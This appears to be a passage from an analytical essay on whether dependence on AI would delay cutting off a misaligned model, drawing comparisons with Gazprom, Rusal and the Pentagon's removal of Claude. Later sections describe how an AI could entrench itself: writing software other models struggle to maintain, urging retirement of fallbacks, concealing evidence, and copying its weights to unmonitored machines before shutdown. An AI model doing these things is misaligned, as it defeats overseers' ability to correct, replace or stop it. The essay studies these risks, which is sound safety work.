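*On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (Shepherd and Kay, 2012) gives the most direct evidence that dependence can make people seek less information. In five studies of energy, the environment and the economy, people who felt that they didn't understand an issue felt more dependent on the government to handle it. That dependence made them trust the government more, and people who trusted it more preferred not to learn about the issue, particularly when the news might be bad. Learning more could make them critical of a government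 they depended on, which would be uncomfortable.

One of the five studies compared simple and technical descriptions of two obscure energy sources, using only 48 students. All five concerned members of the public, whereas a regulator has staff whose job is to look for problems. The chain still describes many users of AI quite well, because they rely on systems they don't understand and don't much want to read about the faults.

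Among the cases, bank supervision best fits the idea that dependence delays recognition. A supervisor who doesn't press a bank to write down bad loans will never see accounts that show the bank is insolvent. OpenAI ran its hacking tests without monitoring software that would have raised the alarm before the break-in, but nothing suggests that it did so for fear of what the software would find. In several other cases, officials failed to find out how much economic harm acting would do. Treasury didn't ask the aluminium industry, and the Justice Department lacked its own estimate of what convicting HSBC would do. An official who doesn't know how much harm to expect may act hastily, as Treasury did, or accept a frightening forecast from an interested party.

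The cases therefore give the most support for an effect of dependence on action, less for an effect on belief, and the least for an effect on the search for evidence. This ranking could partly reflect differences in what gets recorded, since officials write down their decisions but rarely the questions they chose not to ask.

### How AI researchers describe the danger

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that dependence on AI will reinforce itself. Firms that let AI guide their decisions will outpace those that don't, and business will move too fast for people to follow without still more AI. Eventually people will lose the skills to manage without it, and "the cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive." Governments will become dependent too, because an army that gave up its AI would be outmatched. Nobody will decide to surrender control,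 because each step will save time or money and look sensible at the time.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI seeks power. It argues that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's work. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. The companies can also use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes it harder for the state to act against them.

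On their argument, recognition could also be slow without any wishful thinking, because output could grow quickly while people lost influence over the economy, and the usual statistics would look excellent. Meanwhile, firms and workers would stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, so there might be nobody trained to do the work by the time anyone wanted it done without AI.

Sourbut wrote *Can't we just unplug it?* after officials at the British Foreign Office asked that question. The essay lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off, including speed, concealment, the ability to spread, and dependence. Switching off a system that people rely on harms somebody, who then has a reason to resist. The people included in "we" therefore disagree about who should bear the loss. Sourbut expects emotional attachment to create perhaps as much resistance as money does, and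 the campaign to keep GPT-4o fits that prediction.

In Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, Newman considers the person who has to decide, who will face angry shareholders and customers. That person is familiar with the reasons for keeping the system running, but the reason for stopping it is new and confusing. If the shutdown works, no disaster happens, and critics can say it was unnecessary.

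Newman also describes how reasonable delays accumulate. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have set back the schedule. Managers kept persuading themselves that the forecast was acceptable until it was too late to move it. This sounds more like a change in what the managers believed about the risk than a demand for strong proof before acting.

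The essay's main example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors. A reader objected that the board failed because it never gave a convincing reason, and that people would accept switching off an AI if they had one. The objection has some force, but the first evidence against a misaligned AI may be no more convincing than what the board offered.

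Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to stop a system but lose any workable alternative to it. They don't consider this inevitable, since a tested fallback and people who still know how to do the work keep the decision reversible. Conitzer describes a risk in one proposal for keeping AI safe, which is to give it the goal of being switched off, so that an AI clever enough to escape its limits would shut itself down. If the AI failed to do so for years and people came to rely on it completely, its eventual success would be a disaster. People might also respond to an early shutdown by restarting the AI and making the switch harder to reach.

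Much of this literature is about AI as a whole, but the 2026 cases each concerned one company's models. A world that couldn't do without AI might still manage without Claude or GPT. Dependence therefore protects a particular model less if officials can suspect it without suspecting all the others.

An AI that can plan might also deliberately make itself hard to replace. It could write software that other models struggle to maintain, recommend retiring the older system that would serve as a fallback, or do a job so well that the company stops training people for it. Sourbut notes that any system or designer gains from being hard to unplug, though when discussing dependence the essay emphasizes developers competing for customers. Nobody has reported that the models in the 2026 cases tried to make themselves hard to replace. Such an attempt would be difficult to detect because a helpful model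 from an ambitious company would do many of the same things.

### Reasons to expect less protection

Rival AI models are much closer substitutes for each other than rival gas fields are. A customer can redirect a request to another company's model in seconds, while Germany needed ten months to open its first LNG terminal. Even the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its Claude work elsewhere within seven months, despite unusually strict approval rules and a war under way. If the difficulty of replacing a supplier explains the delays as well as it seems to, a single suspect model should be much less protected from being cut off than Gazprom was.

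But a suspect AI's substitutes may have the same flaw. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a fallback has to be independent of the failure it is meant to cover, and a developer's older model or a rival's model may not be. The more widespread the flaw, the more economic damage a cut-off would do, so officials would be slowest to act on the most dangerous kind of flaw.

Competitors gain from a ban, so their support can offset opposition from the customers who lose. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Claude, and some aluminium producers lobbied for tougher sanctions on Rusal. A shutdown of all AI, by contrast, would leave no winners in the industry. Competitors' support may help less in persuading officials that the danger is real, because officials can discount a warning from a company that would profit. Germany could discount American warnings about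 Nord Stream 2 for that reason. A competitor that uses similar training methods would also hesitate to publicise a flaw that investigators might then look for in its own models.

States accept enormous losses when they think their survival is at stake. In 2020 governments closed large parts of their own economies to slow a pandemic. Losing a few points of GDP would hardly stop a government from cutting off an AI it was convinced might kill its citizens. This is probably the best reason to think dependence can't protect an AI indefinitely. The decision rule gives the same result, since a large enough harm justifies cutting off the AI even when the probability of that harm is small.

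But somebody first has to judge that the threat is mortal. Newman argues that if a lockdown had been severe enough to stamp out Covid in early 2020, people would have called it excessive, because they would never have seen what it prevented. Fear for survival can also be a reason to keep the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival state. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than three chances in a million that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

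Dependence can delay a cutoff without preventing it. Russia eventually lost most of its European gas market, and the Pentagon did remove Claude. The decision rule also suggests that dependence alone causes only a short delay. Suppose an AI could do 1,000 units of harm, and dependence on it raises the harm from cutting it off from 100 units to 300. If the evidence doubles the odds every month, the AI gains about two months. If it also conceals enough evidence that the odds double only every six months, the same increase in dependence gains it almost a year. Concealment multiplies the delay that dependence causes, so investigators who get evidence faster also shorten that delay.

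Whether a two-month delay matters depends on what the AI can do in that time. Gazprom couldn't have used two extra months to make itself impossible to cut off, but an AI might use them to copy its weights to unmonitored machines. A decision to stop it after that would come too late.

### How far the comparison with states goes

Some of what is true of states also applies to AI with little change. Cutting off a supplier also hurts whoever does it, and the people hurt most complain first and know the most about the damage. Customers who expect a settlement put off switching, as Rusal's and Claude's customers did. A supplier's money is worth only what others will give for it.

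In that last respect an AI is weaker than a state. Russia can make its own banks, courts and factories honour the rouble whatever Europe does, and it has an army to defend them. A misaligned AI has no territory, so its computers and bank accounts are under some government's jurisdiction. A broad refusal to deal with it would therefore hurt it more than sanctions hurt Russia, unless a government chose to shelter it.

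A hostile state is easier to recognise than a hostile AI. After Russia invaded Ukraine, nobody in Europe could reasonably dispute its intentions, but Germany had missed or excused the earlier signs. A strategic AI would avoid revealing its intentions so clearly while it still needed its customers. It can also exist in many copies, some under other names, whereas every buyer of Russian gas knew roughly where the gas came from.

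The products also differ. Whatever Gazprom planned, its gas remained as safe to heat a house with until a ban as it had always been, and the harm came from the money paid for it. A misaligned model can do harm through the work itself. A long phase-out, like those that made it bearable to give up Russian gas and Claude, would leave such a model in charge of that work for months after it might have learned that it was going to be replaced.
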